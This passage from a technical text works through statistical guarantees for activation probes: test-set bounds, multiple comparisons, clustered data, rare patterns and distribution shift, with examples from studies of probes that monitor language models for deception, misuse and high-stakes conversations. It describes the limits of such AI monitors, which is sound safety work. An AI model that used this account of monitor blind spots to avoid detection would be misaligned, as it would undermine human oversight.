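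The advantage over Hoeffding grows as the error gets smaller. If the probe had made no mistakes, the binomial limit would be 0.3%, compared with 3.9% for the one-sided Hoeffding limit. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends reporting classification results with a test-set bound. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that every step in the proof of his binomial bound is an equality. This is true only for certain error rates, because the number of mistakes must be a whole number, and for other rates the bound is slightly conservative.

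### What the interval covers

The 95% refers to the random draw of test emails for a fixed probe. Training on 2,000 different emails would produce a different probe, whose true accuracy might be 86%, outside the interval. Measuring how much the training sample matters requires retraining. *RAPTOR* does this with five random splits of each dataset. On CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, the standard deviation of its best-layer accuracy across splits ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on the language model. Each split changes both the training set and the test set, so this figure includes variation from both.

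The test also gives an upper bound on the error of the best linear probe. If her probe errs on at most 11.7% of emails, so does the best one, and its error may be far lower.

The guarantee applies to average accuracy over the population. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) makes the related point that a held-out estimate is not conditional on the individual example. A probe with 90% overall accuracy might be right on 95% of long emails and 60% of short ones, and its accuracy on a rare kind of email hardly affects the overall figure. If the researcher later uses the probe on a different population, the interval no longer applies.

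### Choosing the best of many probes

Suppose she trained 1,600 probes, one for each combination of 16 layers and 100 penalty strengths, and the best of them classified 900 test emails correctly. Picking the highest score favours probes that were lucky on these particular emails. If all 1,600 had a true accuracy of 88% and made their mistakes independently, the best would typically score about 91%.

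She therefore needs intervals that are all correct at once. If each one fails with probability at most δ/1,600, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, which is δ. This is the union bound, and it holds no matter how the failures depend on one another. The simultaneous interval is

ε = √(ln(2 · 1,600/δ) / (2N)) = 0.074.

The interval's width depends only on the logarithm of the number of probes, so testing 1,600 probes instead of one makes it just 73% wider. This is uniform convergence again, over a finite list instead of all linear classifiers. *Ensemble Validation* (2016) explains that binomial limits can replace Hoeffding's in the union bound. For a probe that gets 900 of 1,000 examples right, the interval that holds for all 1,600 probes at once then runs from about 85.5% to 93.5%. This interval is usually still wider than necessary, because probes with similar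 penalties make nearly the same predictions.

The same paper also covers bounds that allow some of the intervals to fail. These would suit a researcher who wants to map how accuracy varies across layers and doesn't need to pick the best one. If each interval fails with probability δ′, the expected number of failures is 1,600δ′, and the probability of more than j failures is at most 1,600δ′/(j + 1). Allowing up to 80 of the 1,600 to fail reduces the margin from 0.074 to 0.058.

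She can avoid the wider interval by making her choice on a separate validation set. *RAPTOR* selects both the penalty and the best layer on validation data, and uses the test set only afterwards. If the researcher set aside 400 of her 2,000 training emails for validation, the chosen probe's test result would again have a margin of ±0.043. Its validation score would still be too optimistic.

Not every study separates the two steps. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested whether a probe that detects wrong answers to medical exam questions still works when the wording changes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical-note shorthand. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400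 questions and tested them on the other 100. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Mishra and colleagues tested every second layer for each style and reported the best result on the test questions. Chosen this way, the layers gave an average AUROC drop of 0.095 from the textbook style to the other three. When they chose each model's layer using the textbook style alone, the drop was 0.160. Different layers may suit different styles, which could explain part of this difference, but choosing on the test questions also favours layers that scored well by chance. Mishra and colleagues call the choice of layer stable because, in the median case, the confidence intervals of eight layers overlapped with that of the best layer. But the overlap also suggests that 100 questions are too few to identify the best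 layer.

### Nested validation

Fixed validation and test sets use up labels that could have gone into training. Cross-validation avoids this by rotating which examples are used for training, validation and testing. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used nested cross-validation to test whether a language model's activations predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model's activations do.

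They divided the questions into ten parts and held out one. On the other nine, they used three-fold cross-validation to choose between two penalty strengths, then trained a probe with the chosen penalty and applied it to the held-out part. They repeated this for all ten parts, so each question's prediction came from a probe whose training and penalty selection excluded that question. In their main results they average over layers, so they don't need to pick one.

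The result describes the procedure more than any single probe, since ten probes made the predictions. Any two of these probes share about eight ninths of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the binomial interval does not strictly apply to the pooled predictions. The same overlap affects the paired t-tests that Ashuach and colleagues run across the ten parts.

These tests use the Bonferroni–Holm method, which builds on the union bound, to correct for multiple comparisons. With nine comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. This protects against selecting the most striking of several results, but it doesn't account for the dependence between the ten parts.

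### Reusing a test set

The union bound for 1,600 probes assumes that the researcher chose all of them before looking at the test set. But a researcher may test a probe, change something in response to the result, and test again, which makes the later probes depend on the test emails.

We can still count the probes she might test. Suppose she learns only whether each result is above or below some target, and the test set affects her choices in no other way. Her second probe is then one of two possibilities, her third is one of four, and so on. Over ten tests, that gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible probes. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of ±0.073, compared with ±0.055 for ten probes fixed in advance.

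If she reacts to the exact score, each test has 1,001 possible outcomes instead of two, and the margin after ten tests is ±0.18. This is a worst case, because it allows for a different next probe after every possible score, and people rarely use test results so efficiently, even by accident. Still, it is safer to learn less from each test. A final test on fresh emails is also worth the effort, because it restores the interval of ±0.043 for the last probe, regardless of what happened before.

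### Examples that are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality and the binomial formula require independent test examples. Probing datasets often violate this, because researchers write many sentences from one template, ask several questions about the same person, or cut one document into many passages. If the probe gets one of these examples wrong, it often gets the related ones wrong too.

Suppose the N test examples form clusters of m examples each. Mistakes in different clusters are independent, while any two mistakes in the same cluster have correlation ρ. Each Xᵢ has variance v = R(1 − R). The variance of the test error adds up the N individual variances and the covariances of the N(m − 1) ordered pairs within clusters:

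Var(T) = (1/N²) · [Nv + N(m − 1)ρv] = (v/N) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would measure the error equally well.

Suppose the researcher's 1,000 test emails are 100 mass mailings with ten slightly different copies each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 emails give only as much information as about 182 independent ones. The approximate 95% margin around her 90% accuracy grows from 1.9 to 4.4 points. More copies of the same mailings would barely help. As the number of copies per mailing (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 200 here. Collecting another 100 mailings with ten copies each would double the effective sample size.

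The correlation is usually unknown, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without it. The share of mistakes in each mailing is a number between 0 and 1, and these 100 shares are independent, so the inequality applies with N = 100 and gives a margin of ±0.136. The margin is this wide because it allows for the worst possible correlation.

A common way to account for the actual correlation is to resample whole clusters. Mishra and colleagues have 200 test examples in each style, but these come from only 100 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They draw 100 questions at random with replacement, keep both answers to every question drawn, and compute the AUROC. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the values as the confidence interval. For Llama-3-8B and the textbook style, the AUROC was 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86.

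They argue that treating the two answers to a question as independent would make the intervals too narrow, but it could also make them too wide. If the score depends largely on the question, the correct and wrong answers receive similar scores, and much of this shared variation cancels out when the two are compared. Resampling whole questions is appropriate in either case. The intervals still leave out the uncertainty from training the probe and from choosing the layer on the test questions, because resampling keeps both the probe and the layer fixed.

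Resampling also needs a reasonable number of clusters. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on another exam collection, they had only 20 test questions, and one AUROC of 0.72 had an interval from 0.54 to 0.88. In another comparison, the textbook examples about rare diseases came from four questions. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 1.00, and both ends of the interval were also 1.00 because resampling can't produce mistakes that aren't in the data. Mishra and colleagues warn that intervals based on so few questions are unreliable.

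### Splitting by group

Related examples cause a different problem when some are in the training set and others in the test set. If the researcher assigns emails at random, copies of the same mailing will end up in both sets. Her test then measures the probe's accuracy on mailings it has already seen, and a wider interval doesn't correct for this. To estimate its accuracy on new mailings, she has to put all copies of a mailing in the same set.

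Mishra and colleagues had to make a similar correction. In an earlier evaluation, they tested the three non-textbook styles on all 500 questions, including the 400 whose textbook versions they had used for training. Using only the 100 held-out questions increased the average drop in AUROC from 0.053 to 0.095 and lowered the AUROC on clinical notes, the hardest style, from 0.70 to 0.63.

*RAPTOR* compares the two kinds of split on CounterFact and on Cities, a set of statements about cities. In the grouped split, all statements with the same subject or city stay together, and 20% of the groups form the test set. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, averaged over six language models, for *RAPTOR*'s method and the nonlinear xRFM.

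| Dataset and method | Random split of statements | Split by subject or city |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, *RAPTOR* | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| CounterFact, xRFM | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Cities, *RAPTOR* | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Cities, xRFM | 99.3% | 99.4% |

On CounterFact, *RAPTOR*'s lead over xRFM shrinks from 1.94 points to 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. That interval comes from only five splits, which are not fully independent because they share the same data. On Cities, both methods are so close to 100% that the choice of split makes no visible difference at the best layer.

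Accuracy on CounterFact rises under the stricter split, possibly because related statements often have opposite labels, though the study doesn't test this explanation. If the training set contains a true statement about the Eiffel Tower, a probe that partly memorises the subject will lean towards "true" for a false statement about it in the test set. Keeping the subject out of training removes this misleading clue. In the medical study, by contrast, a reworded example has the same label as the original, so having seen the original helps. A random split can therefore make a probe look more or less accurate than it would be on new groups, and it can affect two methods differently.

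### What remains for theory to do

For certifying a finished probe, a clean test set, such as the 1,000 test emails, is a better tool than a bound based on training data. Langford recommends test-set bounds for reporting results and sees training-set bounds as more useful for designing learning algorithms. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* mentions that several researchers have found the held-out estimate surprisingly hard to beat.

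But the researcher can only run the test after she has collected her data and trained the probe. She can calculate beforehand that she needs about 3,500 test emails if she expects an error of about 10% and wants a margin of one percentage point. The number of training emails is harder to plan. She could train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 emails and extend the error curve to 20,000, but she would have to assume the curve's shape. Someone who extrapolated from small samples would not have expected double descent, for example.

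Theory also helps to explain a poor result. An error of 30% could mean that the layer hardly separates the classes, that the penalty is too weak, or that there are too few examples. These explanations lead to different predictions, which the researcher can test but would not have reached from the test score alone. For example, a stronger penalty should help a great deal if the probe is fitting noise in thousands of directions, but hardly at all if even the best linear probe is poor.

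Finally, labels may be too scarce to set any aside. Suppose a company has 40 confirmed cases of deception by its model and wants to know what share of such cases a probe would miss. Holding back 20 for testing halves the number available for training. Even if the probe detects all 20, the binomial upper bound on its miss rate is still 13.9%. A training-set bound could in principle use all 40 cases both to train the probe and to bound its miss rate.

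*Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) presents a theorem that combines any training-set bound with any test-set bound. The simplest combination gives each bound half of δ and uses the lower of the two results. In this example, that would raise the test-set bound from 13.9% to 16.8%, so combining would help only if the training-set bound were below 13.9%. At present that is unlikely. The sharpest PAC-Bayes bound in the earlier example was 32%, and it required 2,000 emails and a wide margin.

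## How pattern frequency limits what the probe learns

Every error rate so far has been an average over the population. Suppose the emails fall into kinds, such as newsletters, receipts and fake invoices. If kind k makes up a share qₖ of all emails and the probe misclassifies a share Rₖ of that kind, its true error is

R = Σ qₖRₖ.

As noted earlier, a rare kind hardly affects this average.

### What an average leaves out

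Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is a fake invoice. The researcher's 2,000 training emails contain two on average, and they contain none with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.135. If the probe classifies every fake invoice as ordinary email, this adds 0.1 percentage points to its true error. She can't detect this failure from the test score, because the 95% interval around her 90% accuracy is almost 4 points wide. Her 1,000 test emails also contain only one fake invoice on average, and none with probability 0.37.

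A bound on the average error rate R gives only a weak bound for each kind of email. Since qₖRₖ can't exceed R, the error rate on kind k is at most R/qₖ. Even if R is guaranteed to be at most 5%, the probe could therefore misclassify every email of any one kind that makes up less than 5% of the total. The researcher would have to show that the probe's true error is below 0.01% to conclude from the average alone that it misses at most 10% of fake invoices.

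A hundred rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, together make up 10% of all email. Her probe would have the same 10% test error whether it misclassified every email of those kinds and no others, or made errors evenly across all kinds.

### Testing the pattern itself

To find out how the probe does on fake invoices, she has to test it on fake invoices. Suppose she draws m of them at random and the probe classifies all of them correctly. The 95% binomial limit is then the error rate r at which (1 − r)ᵐ equals 0.05, which gives

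r = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question.

If the test set contains one fake invoice and the probe gets it right, the upper limit on its error for fake invoices is 95%. With two, it is 78%. Bringing the limit down to 5% requires 59 fake invoices without a mistake, and a random sample would need about 59,000 emails to contain that many. Even a good probe that misses only 2% of fake invoices has a 70% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 59. Allowing one mistake raises the requirement to 93 fake invoices.

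Ignoring this limit can produce many unsupported claims at once. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, looked for RNA features that never occur in normal tissue. Under one criterion, applying the rule of three left adequate support for the absence of only 8 of 981 candidates. A rare feature will probably be missing from a small reference sample even if it occurs in normal tissue.

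### Kinds that never appeared in the sample

A researcher can only test the kinds of pattern she has thought of. The total probability of all kinds that do not occur in a sample is called the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

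The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. Suppose the researcher sorts 20 emails and finds eight newsletters, five receipts, three lottery scams and one email each of four other kinds. The estimate is 4/20, so about one new email in five should be of a kind she has not seen.

This is because a kind with frequency q is absent from n emails with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It occurs exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is close to 1 for a rare kind. For example, 2,000 training emails would on average miss 13.5 of the hundred kinds with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and contain 27 of them exactly once. These kinds therefore add 1.35% to both the expected missing mass (13.5/1,000)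 and the expected estimate (27/2,000).

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.617/n, which for 2,000 emails means a typical error of at most 1.8 percentage points. The missing mass itself also varies between samples, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound on this variation. With 2,000 emails, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than 3.9 points with probability at most 5%. But when the missing mass is small, the estimate can be wrong by a large factor, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator avoids this for every population.

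The estimated missing mass also depends on how finely the researcher divides her emails into kinds. If she counts every email as its own kind, each kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%. A useful division puts two emails in the same kind if training on one would help the probe classify the other. Even then, the probe may classify some unseen kinds correctly, so the missing mass is an upper bound on the error they can cause.

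A kind of example that occurs only once in training poses a different problem. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to accurate prediction is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, rather than label noise. Fitting an example whose label looks like an outlier can therefore lower the true error, because it may be the only example of its kind. But as *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) explains, such an example can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one. The researcher's only fake invoice looks much like a real invoice wrongly labelled spam. A penalty strong enough to stop her probe from fitting wrong labels may also stop it from learning from that invoice.

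### Rare positives and false alarms

Often the rare pattern is the very thing the probe is meant to detect. Suppose a company monitors conversations with its language model, and 1 in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Its probe has a recall of 0.9, meaning that it flags 90% of these attempts, and a false-positive rate of 0.01, meaning that it also flags 1% of harmless conversations. Among a million conversations there are 100 attempts at misuse, of which the probe flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is

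90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

The probe has still narrowed a million conversations to about 10,000, which helps if a system that uses more compute then checks them. But if people have to read them, they will find one attempt at misuse in every 112 flagged conversations.

Accuracy and AUROC can both be high despite this problem. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. AUROC compares a random positive example with a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on how rare positives are. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, a recall of 0.9 at a false-positive rate of 0.01 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.995. With these distributions, raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 10⁻⁴ would increase precision to 31% but reduce recall to 46%.

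The researcher also needs many negative examples to show that false alarms are rare. By the rule of three, she would need about 30,000 independent harmless conversations with no false alarms to establish a false-positive rate of at most 10⁻⁴. A probe whose true rate is half that would pass this test only 22% of the time. Her test set has only 500 ordinary emails, so even with no false alarms on them, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 0.6%. At that rate, with a recall of 0.9 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would be only 1.5%.

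### Training with a handful of positives

A rare pattern also has few positive examples in the training data. By one rule of thumb, logistic regression needs ten cases of the rarer class per input variable, which would be about 41,000 positives in 4,096 dimensions. In work presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes do with only one to ten positives. They compared training on all the available negatives with training on a small balanced set.

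For spam, they used the language model Gemma-2-9b and up to 1,750 ordinary emails. For dishonesty, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 340 honest answers from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. They compared 13 types of probe, not all of them linear, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the average of the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

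| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The variance of the difference between class averages, given earlier, is T₁/n₁ + T₀/N, where n₁ and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term, so the benefit is limited. If both classes have total variance T, five examples of each give a variance of 0.40T. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 halves this to about 0.20T, the same as ten examples of each, and further negatives hardly reduce it. With 100 positives, the variance is already so small that halving it changes little. Additional negatives may also help by including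 more kinds of harmless text, which this calculation leaves out.

The paper's title, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, overstates these results, because a probe can improve on balanced training and still be unreliable. The test sets are half positive and half negative. This doesn't distort AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but neither metric shows how few alarms would be genuine if positives were as rare as in the monitoring example.

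The averages also cover only the five best probe types, apparently chosen by their test results, since the main experiments have no validation set. Someone with three confirmed cases of deception would not know which five work best. For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only emails that the language model classified correctly when asked, to test whether a probe finds information the model already has. The emails this removed might have been hard for the probe too. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for current models and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new forms of misalignment.

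They also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam, based on the one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives with these generated emails raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance generally fell with ten or twenty times as many positives, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. If all the real examples are lottery scams, more emails in the same style will not help the probe recognise a fake invoice.

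Better inputs can also compensate for scarce examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, almost all zero for any given text. If one of these features already stands for spam, the probe should need few examples to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In one experiment, they varied the size of the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. In another, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, with the same share in the test set.

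For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of several methods, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Including these probes did not improve average test AUROC at any training size or share of positives. The experiments don't cover very rare positives, since 5% is 500 times as common as 1 in 10,000. A feature can also recognise one kind of example and miss another. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

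### When examples of one kind do not help with another

If training on English examples doesn't help a probe classify French ones, even a large English dataset gives it little useful data for French. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much this matters for three kinds of monitor: those that detect high-stakes situations, those that detect replies that could harm a person, and those that check whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

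Four language models generated the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them and tested each probe on 14 separate datasets: four for high-stakes situations, four for harmful replies and six for instruction following. The main experiments use Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probe computes a linear score for each token and takes a weighted average of the scores.

To compare learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

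A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where A(n) is the AUROC after n training examples, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches, and k its steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half of its total gain, so m is called the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 conversations, with prompts that described the test collections, cost the high-stakes probes at most 0.024 AUROC and the instruction probes between 0.076 and 0.208.

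Another experiment suggests that instruction following is not simply harder to learn. Checkervarty treated each test collection as one kind of conversation. For instruction following, one kind contains replies that refuse a harmless request, and another contains replies that contradict a document the user supplied. He compared probes trained only on the kind being tested with probes trained on a mixture of all kinds. He also trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, which gives the transfer AUROC. The table shows medians for generated conversations, with medians for real ones in brackets.

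| Monitor | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 (12) | 8 (16) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful replies | 7 (9) | 18 (20) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Instruction following | 11 (17) | 117 (75) | 0.80 (0.59) |

(The figures for mixtures differ from the earlier medians because this test used only conversations written from the more detailed prompts.)

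All three monitors learn quickly from examples of the right kind, but they differ when trained on a mixture of kinds. If examples of one kind of instruction following didn't help with the others, only one in six examples in the mixture would help with a given kind, and the monitor would need six times as many. It needed a median of 5.3 times as many for generated conversations and 4.7 times as many for real ones. The monitor for high-stakes situations needed only 1.2 and 1.5 times as many, so almost any example helped with every kind. Checkervarty attributes to this difference 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts for generated conversations, and 66% for real ones.

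Examples transfer better between kinds of high-stakes situation than between kinds of harmful reply, although both concepts have four kinds, so the number of kinds alone doesn't explain the result. The angle between directions doesn't explain it either. The directions, measured as the difference between class averages for each kind, were nearly at right angles to one another for all three concepts, including high-stakes situations, where the kinds could replace one another in training.

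To plan a dataset, Checkervarty suggests listing the K kinds that the monitor should cover, measuring the transfer AUROC T on a small generated set, and multiplying the number of examples needed for one kind by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

This equals 1 if transfer is perfect and K if it is no better than chance. For the real instruction data it gives 1 + 2 · 5 · 0.41, or about 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 real collections and 8 of the 13 generated ones.

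The absolute half-gain sizes are less reliable than the comparison between monitors. With a half-gain size of 22, the probe has made only half of its gain after 22 examples, so that number isn't necessarily enough. Training also stopped when performance no longer improved on a separate set of 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations, which the half-gain sizes don't count. Many individual estimates are very uncertain, with intervals that span more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves. The ordering of the monitors also held for real conversations and was broadly the same on three smaller language models, although it was tested on only three concepts.

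The researcher's total of 2,000 emails therefore matters less than how many she has of each kind that the other kinds don't cover. Suppose fake invoices are such a kind, and the probe needs about ten of them to make half of its possible gain. She would have to label about 15,700 randomly sampled emails to have a 95% chance of getting at least ten. Searching for ten fake invoices and adding them to the training set takes much less work. The training set is then no longer a random sample of her email, so bounds that assume a random sample don't apply directly. She can still measure the average error on a random test set, and the error on fake invoices with a separate test.

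### Frequency in the pretraining corpus

Adding fake invoices to the probe's training set helps only if the language model's activations distinguish them from real ones. This may depend on how often a pattern occurred in the model's own training text.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this question for facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They used 24 types of fact, called relations, each with many subject-object pairs, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet. They counted how often the subject and object of each pair occurred together in the pretraining data. They tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

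Merullo and colleagues did not train probes. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map from the subject's activation s in a middle layer to the final activation that produces the object:

o ≈ Ws + b.

They calculated W and b from the network's own derivatives, averaged over eight examples. They tested the map by using it to edit the activation for Miles Davis, to try to make the model name another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

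The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of times that subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the stage of training made little difference. Relations with enough occurrences usually had a high score even after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the full training run.

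Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining models again on altered data. Frequently mentioned facts may also have a simpler structure or more uniform wording, and either could make a linear map work better. The thresholds come from only three models and are averages over whole relations, so they don't apply to individual facts. The correlation was only 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, though counting word pairs measures mentions of such knowledge less accurately.

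The results don't show how often fake invoices must occur in pretraining for a linear probe to detect them, because one map has to send every musician to the right instrument, whereas a probe only has to separate two classes. A low causality score also doesn't mean that the information is missing. When given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although this relation's causality score was 44% and each star and its constellation had appeared together only 21 times on average.

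Still, the frequencies of fake invoices in the probing dataset and in pretraining would affect different parts of the probe's error. Having few in the probing dataset increases the estimation error. If pretraining included so few that the layer barely separates them from real invoices, the approximation error on them is large. The researcher can distinguish these errors by training the probe on increasing numbers of fake invoices and testing it on others. In Checkervarty's experiments, real examples of the right kind brought the fitted level to an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 in every collection, so those activations contained the information the probe needed. If the researcher's own curve levels off far below that, the likely cause is the layer or the labels.

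## Why the premises of a guarantee rarely hold for large language models

The guarantees so far assume that the researcher draws her emails at random from one supply, that the network's activations don't depend on which emails she draws, and that she later uses the probe on the same supply. She can come close to meeting these assumptions with mail from a single server, but each is much harder to meet if the probe is meant to detect deception or misuse.

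### Populations that nobody can sample

A sampling frame is a list or procedure that lets one draw each member of a population with a known probability, as a mail server's log does for the emails it handled. No such frame exists for all texts in which a language model deceives someone. The known cases are those that people wrote, provoked or caught, and the caught ones may be those that were easiest to detect. A deception probe's true error is its average error over a population, so it is undefined until that population is defined.

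Researchers therefore make their own datasets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, a concept they describe as "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent". They asked GPT-4o to invent situations and write user messages for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with a rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8, and messages whose stakes could be guessed from single words such as "trivial".

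One reply is that a generator also defines a population. If a researcher fixes the language model, the prompts and the filters, she can draw as many independent situations as she can pay for, and the theory applies exactly to what this generator produces. She can also define the correct label as the one GPT-4o assigns. If GPT-4o disagrees with human judges on 5% of messages, the probe's error rate against human labels is at most 5 percentage points higher than its error rate against GPT-4o's labels. McKenzie and colleagues report substantial agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators.

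A guarantee covers only messages that pass the filters used to build the dataset, but a deployed monitor also has to classify the ones they would remove. If the filters remove 30% of messages as ambiguous and the probe errs on 5% of the rest, its error on all messages could be anywhere between 3.5% and 33.5%.

Another reply is to test the probe on many different datasets. McKenzie and colleagues used six, including medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. This is much better than using one, but they picked the datasets by hand, so the results don't support a probabilistic guarantee about other datasets. Even if the six had been drawn at random from all the datasets the probe might face, and it did well on every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of datasets where it does badly would be 39%.

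A company that monitors its own language model is in a better position, since last month's conversations do form a population, and it can sample them from its logs. But the sampled conversations have no labels, so someone has to read them and decide which contain deception. If deception is rare, a random sample will contain few examples of it.

### Texts that the network saw in pretraining

Let φ be the function that turns a text into its representation. If φ doesn't depend on the researcher's emails, the pairs of representation and label are independent draws from one population, as the theory requires. Freezing the network prevents φ from adapting to her emails from then on, but φ may already have adapted to them if they were in the network's training text.

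Suppose her 3,000 emails come from a public archive that was in the network's pretraining data, along with web pages discussing which of the emails were fraudulent. The network may have memorised some of this, and its activations might then reveal the label more clearly for these emails than for new ones. Her test set wouldn't expose the problem, because the 1,000 emails she held out of the probe's training set were also in the pretraining data.

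The guarantee still holds in this case, but for a different population. If the network was trained on the whole archive and she then drew her 3,000 emails from it at random, the network depends on the archive but not on which emails she drew. Her interval is then valid for the archive, but not for tomorrow's mail, whose activations may be less informative. Overlap with pretraining is a special case of using a probe on a population other than the one it was tested on.

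She could test the probe on emails sent after the network's training data end. If the probe is right on 900 of 1,000 archived emails and 860 of 1,000 new ones, the drop is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 7. Memorisation may not be the cause, because newer emails may also cover new topics or use new tricks. To separate the two causes, she would need to compare emails from the same period that were and were not in the training corpus. This is possible in principle for the OLMo models, whose developers published the training data, but she can't look emails up in a secret corpus. Even with an open corpus, a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases and quotations. Emails written by another language model aren't certain to be new either, since that model may reproduce text from its own training data, which could overlap with the probed network's.

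None of this shows that overlap has a large effect on probes. The effect might be negligible for spam, which a network can recognise without having seen the particular message. But researchers can't check this when the corpus is closed.

### What a bound for a new population needs

Suppose the researcher trained and tested her probe on last year's emails and wants to use it on this year's. Write R_old and R_new for the true errors in the two populations. A bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues relates them. It holds for every linear classifier h:

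R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + D + λ.

D measures how differently the two populations look to linear classifiers. For any two linear classifiers, take the share of emails on which they disagree in each population, and subtract one share from the other. D is the largest such difference over all pairs. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes the same bound with half a divergence in place of D. The last term is

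λ = min over g of [R_old(g) + R_new(g)],

which *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls the error of the ideal joint hypothesis. It is small if a single linear classifier does well on both years.

The proof takes three steps. Let g be the classifier that attains the minimum.

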